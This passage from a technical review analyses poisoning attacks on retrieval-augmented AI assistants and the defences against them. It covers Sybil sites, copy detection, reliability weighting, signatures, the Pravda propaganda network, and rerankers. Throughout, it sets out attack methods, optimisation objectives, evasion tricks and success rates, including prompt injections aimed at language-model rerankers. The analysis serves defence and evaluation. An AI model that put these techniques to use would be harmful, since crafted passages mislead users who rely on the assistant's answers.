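Six passages can therefore each have a cosine of 0.90 to the query but average only 0.81 − 0.19/5 ≈ 0.77 with each other, far below the filter's threshold of 0.95, because they lie in different directions from the query. Whether an attacker can find readable text at all six positions is untested.

The filter may remove an honest newcomer's original page as a duplicate. For example, if larger sites reprint a local newspaper's story and the filter keeps the version with the highest score, it may drop the original. An attacker could exploit this by copying a genuine page and tuning the copy to score higher, so that the filter removes the genuine page. Keeping the oldest version would prevent that, but only if the operator has dates that the publisher can't forge.

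### Detecting which sources copy each other

An operator can compare whole sources instead of passages. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for doing this with databases that disagree about simple facts. In its example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all five, and the fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some errors. A plain vote gets three of the five researchers wrong because the copies turn one source's mistakes into a majority.

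Their method looks for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth, since there is only one true answer. They will seldom make the same error independently, because there are many ways to be wrong. The probability that two sources are dependent is

$$P=\left[1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+h\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{hn+\varepsilon-h\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}\left(\frac{1}{1-h}\right)^{k_d}\right]^{-1}$$

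k_t is the number of true statements the two sources share, k_f is the number of false statements they share, and k_d is the number of subjects on which they disagree. The other symbols are assumptions about sources in general: α is the probability of dependence before looking at the data, ε is the error rate, n is the number of possible wrong answers per subject, and h is the share of a copier's statements that it copied. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.2, n = 10 and h = 0.8, the formula gives these probabilities.

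| What the two sources have in common | Probability of dependence |
|---|---|
| One shared true statement | 12% |
| One shared false statement | 82% |
| One shared false statement and three disagreements | 3% |

Once the system has identified that one source copied from another, it can count the copier's vote as 1 − h, or 0.2 here. An original and two copiers then have 1.4 votes instead of three.

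The table also shows how a patient attacker can avoid detection. Two attacker sites that share one lie look independent if they disagree about three minor matters, such as opening hours or the dates of small events. These differences take little effort to write and don't weaken the claim the attacker cares about.

A deeper problem is that the system needs to know which statements are false to tell who is copying, and vice versa. Dong and colleagues alternate between the two estimates until both settle. If attacker sites are already the majority on a subject, the first estimate may accept their lie as true. The system then puts the probability that they are copying at 12% instead of 82%. Two honest new sites that both publish the correct answer would look like copiers, because they share what the system takes to be an error.

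The method also needs data in the form of subjects and values, so a search system would first have to extract claims from free text. It is slow when there are many sources. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report that it takes 10 to 100 times as long as methods that ignore copying, which is why they looked for faster algorithms.

### Weighting sources by their record

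Another reply is to trust sources according to how often they have been right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RA-RAG. Before the system goes into use, the reader answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately, or abstains. At first all sources have equal votes, and the most common answer to each question counts as correct. Each source's reliability r is the share of its answers that match the most common one, and its voting weight becomes N·r − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing.

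With nine sources, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and a source that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1. To answer a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable, takes the first four that have an answer, and holds a weighted vote on those answers.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with nine simulated sources, some mostly truthful (90%) and others mostly false (10% truthful). With four mostly false sources, RA-RAG answered 69.6% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for a plain majority vote. With seven, RA-RAG answered 55.8% correctly, compared with 32.7% for the plain vote, and did as well as a version given each source's true reliability.

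These lying sources didn't cooperate, however. Each one picked its wrong answer at random from a list of nine. Every source had documents on only 60% of the questions, so the seven lying sources produced about 3.8 false answers per question on average, against about 1.5 correct ones from all nine sources. Each of the nine possible wrong answers therefore got only about 0.4 votes, and the correct answer usually got the most. If all seven had agreed on one wrong answer, as Sybil sources would, it would have had 3.8 votes against 1.5 for the correct one. The system would then probably have rated the lying sources as reliable and the honest ones as unreliable.

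An attacker who controls fewer sources can build up their reputations first. A site that publishes accurate pages for a year earns a high weight, and that weight applies in full to one false page. If the system consults four sites, three such sites would outvote the fourth. Hwang and colleagues mention the related risk that someone hacks a reliable account and uses its reputation until the system next updates the weights.

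The formula also gives high scores to sources that nobody can check. If only one source answers a test question, its answer wins the vote and counts as correct, so a site that covered only subjects no one else wrote about would get a perfect score. This helps an attacker who invents subjects as much as it helps an honest specialist. But a new site's measured reliability falls each time it corrects a widespread error.

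Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real statements by two politicians and one X account, using Google News as the evidence. The method estimated the politicians' reliabilities at 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 from fact-checkers' verdicts, and the X account's at 0.66, compared with 0.74. These are good results for well-covered news, but none of the three sources was trying to manipulate the score.

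### Signed documents

An operator can also refuse text whose origin it doesn't know. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for government help services. Publishers digitally sign each document so the system can verify who published it and that nobody has changed it since. The system also multiplies each document's similarity score by its source's trust value τ, which ranges from 1.0 for laws and the official gazette, through 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments, to 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material.

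An agency page with a similarity of 0.60 then scores 0.48, while an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.09. Even a perfect match from an unknown source can't score above 0.10. This almost completely stops new Sybil sites, but also every honest new site without a signature.

Patil tested the system on 500 passages with 63 attack documents. Without a defence, outsiders with no signature succeeded on 13% of questions and forgers on 8%. Signature checks reduced both rates to zero. Signature checks alone didn't change the success rates of attackers who held valid keys, which stayed at 8 and 11%. Patil therefore added checks that compare each new document with existing ones. These brought the rates to zero with or without signatures, so the test doesn't show how much signatures add once the other checks are in place.

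The added checks can also flag honest documents. One flags a new document if too few existing ones resemble it, so it would flag the first notice of a new rule. Another flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative text lies between 0.55 and 0.92, because it may cover the same topic but contradict that text. Many honest updates would fall in that range. Patil reports no false positives, but the only additions listed in the set-up are attack documents, so the checks may not have been tested on any honest new ones.

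An insider can avoid the checks by editing documents already in the collection. When Patil altered single numbers in 20 existing passages, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Storing a fingerprint of each document and comparing it later would reveal such edits. An attacker who got in before the system was installed is harder to deal with. The success rate rose to 5.7% when 5% of the original collection was poisoned, and to about 13% when 10% or more was. These figures come from a small test in which Patil simulated the signatures.

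A signature identifies the key holder, but one person can hold several keys. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if a central authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. A company comes fairly close to meeting this condition because it issues one account to each employee. On the web, an authority that certifies domains would give the owner of three domains three valid certificates.

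### The Pravda network

The clearest real example of many sites under one operator is the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda. PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою* relays a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 150 sites in the network and about 3.6 million articles in 2024, an average of 24,000 per site. If each site has its own registrable domain, the network could use ten of them to fill a page of ten results under a cap of one per domain. A cap of one per owner would limit the network to one result, if the search operator knew which sites belong together.

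Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots. NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false stories to ten chatbots, which repeated them in 33% of cases. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly, PCtipp reports in *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Both results can be true, because NewsGuard asked about stories it knew the network had spread, and a chatbot can repeat a story without naming its source.

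The American Sunlight Project proposed the idea that propagandists mass-produce text to influence language models ("LLM grooming"). In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, it estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. The figure comes from a chain of rough estimates, such as using Google searches to guess what share of news questions to chatbots concern Ukraine. Errors multiply along such a chain, so the method can't establish that 500,000 is a minimum.

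Others emphasize the lack of competing articles more than the volume of articles. GDI (2026), in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. The topics were chosen because they had so little coverage, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. It is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that crafted passages succeed where few genuine ones compete.

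In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources include more than the Pravda network. The share of answers citing them did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

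If the main cause is a lack of competing sources, a cap can do little even when it counts the whole network as one source. On a topic that only the network covers, the one passage the cap allows may be the only relevant result. GDI instead suggests a regularly updated list of excluded sites, which would remove that passage too, as long as the list keeps up with new sites.

Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The plans include copies of Wikipedia, fake think tanks that reuse genuine academic research, and reference sites built for AI companies to collect. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents describe intentions and don't establish that the sites worked. But a fake encyclopedia and a fake think tank have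 less in common than two copies of a news site, so they would be harder to connect, both for a duplicate filter and for a person compiling a list.

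## How much does cross-encoder reranking reduce these attacks?

A cap only works if the operator knows who controls each source. A reranker, usually a *cross-encoder*, doesn't need that information because it scores each passage only by its text.

The measured benefit varies widely. In Qian's experiments, a small cross-encoder lowered the attack success rate by 11 percentage points. When Nie and colleagues combined a cross-encoder with chunking, the success rate of one well-known attack fell by 75 points.

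### Reading the query and the passage together

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes the usual design. The system joins the query and the passage into one text and runs a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, over the whole of it. Each layer of a transformer computes a new vector for every word as a weighted average of information from the words it can see, a step known as *attention*:

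$$h_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

Here v_j is the information from word j, and a_ij is how much word i draws on it. In an embedding model, both words always belong to the same text. In a cross-encoder, one word can come from the query and the other from the passage. If the question is how long a passport renewal takes, the words "how long" can draw directly on "three weeks" in the passage. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a single number. The two scores are therefore

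$$s_{\text{retriever}}=E(q)\cdot E(p),\qquad s_{\text{reranker}}=g(q\oplus p)$$

where g is the whole cross-encoder. The reranker's score doesn't depend on the stored vectors, so two passages with the same embedding can get very different scores from it.

A passage optimised only for its position in embedding space may lose its advantage when a cross-encoder reranks it. A model's score can be treated as the passage's real relevance plus an error. Suppose the retriever and the reranker both score a genuine passage at 0.75, and the retriever scores two crafted passages at 0.85 each. The first is off-topic, with a relevance of 0.20 and an error of 0.65. The second is on topic but gives a false answer, with a relevance of 0.70 and an error of 0.15. A reranker that makes neither error scores them at 0.20 and 0.70. The off-topic passage drops far down the list, while the on-topic one falls just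 below the genuine passage and may well stay in the top ten.

Real rerankers also make errors, probably including some of the same ones as the retriever, because developers often train both kinds of model on the same data. The example still shows why it matters, in the experiments, how much of a crafted passage's score comes from real relevance to the query.

### What each candidate costs

Comparing two stored vectors of 768 numbers takes about 1,500 additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for transformers is two operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, a small cross-encoder with 22 million parameters needs a few billion operations to process a query and a passage of 150 tokens together, and it must do this at query time.

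In Qian's tests, a cross-encoder of this size added 120 milliseconds per query. Qian doesn't state how many candidates were scored, but the time per candidate would be 2.4 milliseconds for a pool of 50 and 1.2 for a pool of 100. Even at 1.2 milliseconds, scoring all 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO would take about three hours per query, so operators rerank only a small pool. *Embedding Inference Attack* gives typical sizes of 50 candidates in and three to five out.

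### Passages built for the retriever alone

Two studies isolate the effect of reranking. They optimise passages against a retriever alone, then send them to a reranker without chunking them first. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise documents that rank low for a query. It appends a document already relevant to the query, then swaps words for synonyms to bring the combined text's embedding closer to the query's. The attacker's own text stays off-topic.

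On MS MARCO's collection of whole documents, the attack put 36% of a mixed set of targets into the retriever's top ten and 75% into its top hundred. After the reranker reordered the top hundred, the crafted documents in it had an average rank of 75 and reached the top ten in 8.2% of cases. Since only 75% of the targets reached the top hundred, about 6% of all targets would end up in the top ten, compared with 36% without the reranker.

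After reranking, the crafted documents did slightly worse than chance. A document placed at random among a hundred would rank about 50th on average and reach the top ten 10% of the time. Only the crafted documents that had started closest to the top did better, reaching the top ten 13.5% of the time. These results give little support to Wei and colleagues' conclusion that their documents remain effective against the reranker.

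An earlier attack, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023), did even worse. By embedding similarity, 31% of the mixed targets reached the top ten, but after reranking only 2.1% of those in the pool were in the top ten, or about 1.5% of all targets. Both experiments used the same kind of retriever and reranker, so the results are better evidence about off-topic documents than about rerankers in general.

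### Fluent passages, one per question

Qian's crafted passages have much more real relevance. The attack, SilentRetrieval, starts with the passage that the retriever already ranks first for the target question, adjusted to about 100 tokens. It replaces words, up to three at a time, to keep the passage's embedding close to the question's while holding its perplexity below 50. A language model then appends a sentence stating the false answer in the same style.

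The finished passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine ones. Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of the finished passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 83.3% of passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method.

Qian then tested several defences on Natural Questions, with one crafted passage per question. *Hybrid search* combines the embedding score with a keyword score from BM25. In *passage isolation*, the reader model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system returns the most common answer. The rates are in percent.

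| Defence | Hit rate at 5 | Hit rate at 10 | Attack success rate | Added or relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 84.6 | 57.5 | – |
| Reranker (22 million parameters) | 62.4 | 73.2 | 46.8 | +120 ms |
| Hybrid search | 68.1 | 79.2 | 52.3 | not given |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7 | 67.3 | 41.5 | +120 ms |
| Isolation, 5 passages | 76.8 | 84.6 | 38.2 | 5 times |
| Isolation, 10 passages | 76.8 | 84.6 | 31.4 | 10 times |
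| All three, 5 passages | 54.7 | 67.3 | 25.6 | 6 times |
| All three, 10 passages | 54.7 | 67.3 | 21.3 | 11 times |

The smallest reranker lowered the hit rate at 10 by 11.4 points. A model with 33 million parameters lowered it a further 4.3 points, to 68.9%, but one nearly seven times as large, with 220 million, gained only another half a point, bringing it to 68.4%. The 33-million-parameter model added 180 milliseconds of latency, and the 220-million-parameter model added 340.

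Hybrid search and reranking seem to catch different passages. Hybrid search alone lowered the hit rate by 5.4 points and the reranker alone by 11.4. Together they lowered it by 17.3, about the sum of the two.

Isolation was the most effective single defence against wrong answers, although it leaves the hit rate unchanged because it acts after retrieval. The attack's remaining success rate of 38.2% is surprisingly high. With one crafted passage among five, the false answer normally gets one vote, so it can win only if no other answer gets two. The rate suggests that the reader often drew a different answer from each genuine passage or found none. A stronger reader than Llama-2-7B-Chat might extract the same answer from several genuine passages more often.

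This reader gave the attacker's answer to 21.3% of questions even when the crafted passage contained no false claim. The rate was also 21.3% with the strongest combination of defences, so they may have removed nearly all of the effect of the false claims. This is uncertain because the baseline without false claims was measured on a system without defences. Relative to that baseline, the reranker alone removed about 30% of the attack's effect (10.7 of 36.2 points).

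The drop under reranking is probably small because much of the text in the crafted passages comes from the retriever's top result for the question. A reranker that judges relevance correctly should still rank them high. In a separate test without a reranker, Qian varied the starting passage. Starting from random passages on the right topic lowered the hit rate at 10 by 6.3 points, and starting from random passages from the whole collection lowered it by 22.1. This shows how much the attack depends on starting from a relevant text.

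The first section noted that hit rates were identical with and without the false sentence. That seems even odder given that adding such a sentence to the original, unoptimised passage left a hit rate at 10 of only 38.2%, so the addition can change a passage's ranking substantially. Qian explains that the optimisation prepares the passage for the addition, but identical rates are still unlikely. Differences of a point or two in these tables therefore deserve little weight.

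### When the attacker also targets the reranker

An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account, here by optimising the passage for the reranker's score as well. Attacks on rerankers predate RAG's popularity. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) describes adding or changing words to promote a low-ranked document or demote a high-ranked one, for one query or a set of queries.

Targeting only the reranker isn't enough, though, because words that raise a document's ranking in the reranker can lower it in the retriever. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* reports a test of PRADA, an existing attack that replaces words to raise a reranker's score. PRADA improved the reranker's ranking for 96.7% of the target documents, but when the altered documents went back through the retriever, 38.6% of them no longer made the pool of 100. On MS MARCO's shorter passages, with a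 pool of 1,000, the loss was 10.6%.

An adaptive attacker therefore has to satisfy both. Qian's version maximises

$$\lambda_1 s_{\text{retriever}}(q,d)+\lambda_2 s_{\text{reranker}}(q,d)-\lambda_3\max(0,\mathrm{PPL}(d)-\tau)$$

where PPL(d) is the perplexity of the passage d, τ is the perplexity limit, and the λs set the weight of each goal. The last term costs nothing until the perplexity exceeds the limit. The attacker optimised against the same family of cross-encoder that the system used.

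Against the small reranker, this raised the hit rate at 10 from 73.2 to 79.4%, recovering 6.2 of the 11.4 points that the defence had removed. The attack success rate rose from 46.8 to 51.2%. Against the reranker combined with hybrid search, Qian also rewarded keyword overlap. The hit rate then rose from 67.3 to 71.6%, recovering 4.3 of the 17.3 points removed, and the success rate rose from 41.5 to 44.1%.

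Making one passage took 42 minutes against the reranker and 51 against the combination, up from 15. Average perplexity rose by about two to three points, which would hardly help a filter detect the passages. The extra computing time matters little to an attacker with one target question, but for 1,000 questions it adds 450 hours against the reranker alone.

These results probably understate what an adaptive attacker can do. In Qian's method, the attacker optimises the text before the language model adds the sentence with the false claim, so the finished text is never tuned for the reranker. But the attacker also had a reranker that closely matched the system's, which a real attacker may not have. Qian did not test the adaptive attack against the two larger rerankers.

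### Chunking and reranking at once

Nie and colleagues built an attack that optimises the text with the false answer already in it. They call it chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning (CRCP), and it is the cut-resistant attack from the first section. GPT-4o first drafts a neutral-sounding text that leads to the attacker's answer. The method then replaces words to maximise

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{ret}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{rr}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{coh}}-\lambda_4 L_{\text{boundary}}$$

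L_ret is the similarity between the query and the document's chunks, averaged over several chunk sizes, and L_rr is the reranker's score for a chunk. L_coh, the "coherence" term, is the average cosine between the query's embedding and the vector of each word in the chunk. L_boundary measures how much a chunk's similarity changes when the chunk boundary moves slightly, and the method is designed to keep this change small. The finished document has several passages that each make sense alone and contain the false answer.

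The researchers compared CRCP with three earlier attacks: the form of PoisonedRAG that puts a copy of the question before the false text, Choi and colleagues' attack from the section on caps, and Joint-GCG, which optimises a passage against the retriever and the reader together. The table gives results, in percent, for Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader. "Full" means a system with chunking and a reranker, and "simple" means one with neither.

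| Attack | Attack success, simple | Attack success, full | Correct answers, simple | Correct answers, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| Choi and colleagues' attack | 90.2 | 15.1 | 18.4 | 42.2 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| CRCP | 92.8 | 92.2 | 15.4 | 13.6 |

The pattern was the same on HotpotQA and MS MARCO and with five other readers, from Llama-2-7B to DeepSeek-R1. In the full system, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 12 to 17% of questions, Joint-GCG on 27 to 37% and CRCP on 89 to 96%. CRCP was about equally effective against two rerankers, MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base. Four published defences, which change how the system filters or uses retrieved text, lowered CRCP's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o from 92% to between 69 and 84%.

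The full system adds both chunking and reranking, so these figures don't isolate the reranker's effect. Chunking alone can defeat an attack. The results don't include the chunk size for this comparison, but CRCP's 92% fits its separate results for 512-character chunks (89 to 94%) and not those for 128-character chunks (80 to 85%). With 512-character chunks, the older attacks kept about 70% of their similarity to the query. If a whole document had a cosine similarity of 0.95, its best chunk would score about 0.67, below a genuine passage at 0.75. That chunk would rank lower in the candidate pool or miss the pool altogether, and if it missed, the reranker would have played no part in stopping it.

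### What the ablation supports

Nie and colleagues ran an *ablation* of CRCP, removing one part at a time to see how much each contributes. They tested it in the full system, again on Natural Questions. The rates are in percent, and the last column gives the loss with GPT-4o in points.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.2 | 93.1 | – |
| No boundary term | 61.3 | 62.7 | 30.9 |
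| No reranker term | 55.8 | 56.1 | 36.4 |
| No coherence term | 43.4 | 44.2 | 48.8 |
| Retrieval term only | 14.2 | 15.3 | 78.0 |

The paper's text does not match these numbers. It describes the reranker term as the most important one and puts the losses from removing the coherence and boundary terms at 19 and 11 points. In the table, those losses are 49 and 31 points, and removing the coherence term causes the largest loss. The coherence term has little to do with the reranker or with coherence in the everyday sense, since the retriever computes it and it gives higher scores to words closer to the query.

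The version without the reranker term never used the reranker's score, yet it succeeded on 56% of questions with the reranker in place, compared with 13 to 32% for the older attacks. A text that a language model wrote to answer the question, and that survives chunking, can thus get past a reranker more often than not without being tuned for it. This suggests that a good part of the 75-point fall comes from how the older passages were built and how chunking affects them, and less of it from a reranker's general resistance to crafted text.

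The sensitivity test has problems too. It varies the weight of one term and keeps the others fixed. The table gives the mean attack success rate for the two readers at each weight of the reranker term. The value at zero weight comes from the ablation.

| Weight of the reranker term | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 (default) | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 56.0 | 45.7 | 71.6 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 89.6 |

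According to a note in the paper, success stays at or above 91.5% for weights between 1 and 3, but at a weight of 1 it is 71.6%. Strangely, a small weight also did worse than none. The reported variation between runs, under 1.2 points, is far too small to explain the ten-point gap.

Nie and colleagues also claim that an attacker who doesn't know the system's reranker can substitute one trained on MS MARCO. They cite the ablation as evidence, but it doesn't compare rerankers, so it can't support the claim. In their main setting, the attacker's models come from the same architecture family as the victim's.

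The large gap between CRCP and the older attacks is still credible. It appears in all 18 combinations of dataset and reader, and the mistakes in the text don't affect it. The ranking of the four terms is much less certain.

### Why the benefit ranges from 11 points to 75

Part of the difference comes from the attack's success rate before reranking. Qian also ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, and without a reranker it succeeded on 48.2% of questions, compared with 88.2% in Nie and colleagues' simple system, so reranking could not have lowered Qian's rate by 75 points. Qian planted one crafted passage per question, whereas the original attack used five, and the reader models and document collections also differed.

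The two studies also count success differently. Qian asked GPT-4 whether the answer endorsed the false claim. Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer matched the attacker's target, and an answer as correct if it contained the right one. For PoisonedRAG in the simple system, these two rates add up to 120.8%. If both cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both correct and successful attacks, perhaps because they mentioned both possibilities. Dahal and Xiong distinguish mentioning a target answer from endorsing it. Counting only endorsements would probably lower the 88%, and with it the measured benefit of the defence.

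Comparing the reductions as proportions narrows this difference but doesn't eliminate it. The reranker cut SilentRetrieval's attack success by about a fifth, while chunking and reranking together cut PoisonedRAG's by 85% and Joint-GCG's by two-thirds.

The remaining gap probably comes from chunking and from the passages themselves. Wei and colleagues' experiment had no chunking, and the reranker still removed about five-sixths of the top-ten placements. Their targets were off-topic documents with relevant text attached, whereas Qian's passages were relevant from the start and lost little. This suggests, as in the example of the two crafted passages, that a reranker removes most passages that only look relevant to the embedding model and far fewer of those that really discuss the question. No study has checked this directly by testing both kinds with the same reranker, pool size and scoring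 rule.

The lower figures are the better guide for an operator, because an attacker with a language model can easily write a passage that addresses the question. Nie and colleagues' ablation suggests that such a passage often gets past the reranker even when the attacker has no access to it.

### Rerankers of other kinds

Some rerankers check for signs of manipulation instead of relevance. Tran and colleagues describe GRADA, which links the retrieved documents by their similarity to one another and uses those links to lower the rank of suspected crafted passages. *ProGRank* (2026) adjusts the ranking with signals from the retriever, without a second model. Results for an ordinary cross-encoder don't apply to either.

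A growing number of systems use a general language model as the reranker, and this can help an attacker. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this setup on product search in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They used seven attacks that add text to a product's description to make a language model recommend the product. Several are *prompt injections*, text that a model may follow as an instruction. Qwen3-8B, the reranker, read ten products at once and ranked them, then recommended three.

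The attacked product started in tenth place. When the reader received all ten products, adding the reranker raised the attacks' average success by 16.5 points, because the reranker first moved the product up the list. The average increase was 25.5 points for the four attacks written in ordinary language and 4.5 points for the three that optimise strings of tokens. Sending the reader only the top five products reduced the overall increase by 4.6 points.

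The set-up favoured the attacker, who could optimise against the same model that served as both reranker and reader. The result may not carry over to a cross-encoder that only outputs a score, because it does not follow instructions. The retriever did stop some of these attacks. When Yin and colleagues put the altered descriptions back into the index, about a fifth of them dropped out of the retriever's top ten. For the attack that used a fixed block of instructions, about two-fifths dropped out, because the added text made the description a poorer match for the query.

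## Why can a reranker prefer an irrelevant or false passage?

A reranker can place a crafted passage above a genuine one by giving a high relevance score to text that has little to do with the query. It can also score relevance correctly and still rank a false passage first, because a passage can answer the question directly and be wrong. A reranker that scored relevance more accurately would make fewer errors of the first kind, but it would be no better at ranking false answers lower.

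### A false passage can be perfectly relevant

Suppose someone asks how long a passport renewal takes, and the candidate pool contains these two passages, both invented for this example.

- True: "Processing times depend on the season and on how you apply. Most online applications take about three weeks, but allow longer before the summer holidays."
- False: "A passport renewal takes three days."

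In the Deep Learning tracks of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, human judges grade passages from 0 to 3. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the grade definitions. A 3 means that the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A 2 means that it has an answer, but the answer may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information". A 1 means that the passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 means that it has nothing to do with the query.

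The false passage fits the description of a 3. The true one might also get a 3, but a strict judge could give it a 2 because its answer comes with conditions. A judge who knew the real processing time might take "the exact answer" to mean the correct answer, but the scale doesn't require judges to check that an answer is true.

Rerankers, like retrievers, learn from relevance labels. In effect, a reranker learns to estimate

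$$g(q\oplus p)\;\approx\;P(\text{a judge would mark } p \text{ as relevant to } q)$$

where g(q ⊕ p) is the reranker's score for query q and passage p. Two passages that answer a question equally directly have the same target score, whether or not the answers are true. A model could learn to prefer true passages only if the training data contained false ones marked down for being false, and judges don't assign relevance labels on that basis.

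*Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) explains that monoT5, a common cross-encoder, is trained to output "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for any other. These labels are misleading because they describe relevance, not factual accuracy. For the query "arguments that the Earth is flat", a sincere flat-Earth pamphlet should get "true", since the user wants to know what the arguments are. A relevance score therefore can't be used to check whether a passage is factually correct.

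The false passages that survived reranking in Lee and Kim's benchmark are consistent with this explanation. It is still hard to say how often real rerankers put a false passage above a true one, because most experiments vary a passage's relevance rather than its truth. Relevance errors are much better documented.

### Inserting text into ordinary passages

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested five embedding models, four rerankers and two language models that grade relevance. Their attacks used no optimisation. They inserted the full query or only its keywords into random passages and strings of random words. They also inserted unrelated sentences into passages that already answered the query. They varied the position of the inserted text and repeated it up to three times.

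The main tests used queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and the MS MARCO collection, and paired each query with five random passages. The copied query came at the start of the passage. The table shows the percentage of altered passages that reached the top five. These rates move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies roughly a hundred queries.

| Model | Random passage, query copied once | Random passage, query copied three times | Relevant passage, unrelated sentence at the start | Relevant passage, unrelated sentence at the end |
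|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding models* | | | | |
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 1.4 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 46.8 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 18.4 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| Arctic-base | 4.3 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 83.9 |
| *Rerankers* | | | | |
| MiniLM | 36.9 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6 | 57.1 | 42.1 | 88.0 |
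| RankT5-base | 8.5 | 42.5 | 74.4 | 97.3 |

Adding one copy of the query to a random passage put it in the top five 36.9% of the time with the MiniLM reranker and 1.6% of the time with the BGE-base embedding model. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the passage faced different competition. The embedding model ranked it against all 8.8 million passages in the collection, while the reranker ranked it against only the 100 that a BM25 keyword search had returned. A keyword search may leave out some of the best passages, which makes the top five easier to reach.

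The four rerankers scored the same pool, so the range from 8.5% to 36.9% reflects differences between them. Even 8.5% is striking for a passage whose only connection to the query is the copied line.

### Copied queries

Repeating the query helped the attacker with every embedding model and reranker tested. With three copies, the embedding models were nearly as easy to mislead as the rerankers, even though the embedding models faced a harder test. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that filling the available space with copies worked less well than a single copy, so a few repetitions may help where many do not. A single copy also worked much better in their tests than it did here, probably because they added the query to a short statement, while MS MARCO passages average 58 words and dilute it more.

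The position of the copy mattered too. When Tamber and Lin moved it from the start of the passage to the end, MiniLM's rate fell from 36.9% to 15.1% and MonoT5-large's from 25.6% to 1.9%, but RankT5-base's rose from 8.5% to 12.6%.

The web queries were among the hardest to attack. When a random passage contained one copy of the query, MonoT5-large ranked it first for 4 to 5% of them. On other collections, it did so for 15% of questions about COVID-19 research, 51% of nutrition and medical queries, 75% of financial questions, 85% of scientific claims and 99% of claims about climate change.

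Tamber and Lin suggest that the attack works so well on the last two collections because their queries are claims rather than questions. A passage that repeats a claim word for word looks like an excellent match for it. Someone who enters a doubtful claim to check it could then find the same claim at the top of the results, with no evidence for or against it. Phrasing can't fully explain the attack's success, though, because the financial queries aren't claims and the rate there was still 75%.

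An attacker would do better to start from a passage on the right topic. Tamber and Lin took the passage that each model ranked fifth for a query and added one copy of the query at the start. This moved the passage to first place in 71% of cases with MonoT5-large and 55% with BGE-large, compared with 4.5% and 0% for random passages. A false but on-topic passage may rank fifth without manipulation, and adding the query could often move it to first. Unlike the optimised attacks on cross-encoders in the previous section, this method needs no access to the reranker.

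### An unrelated sentence in a good passage

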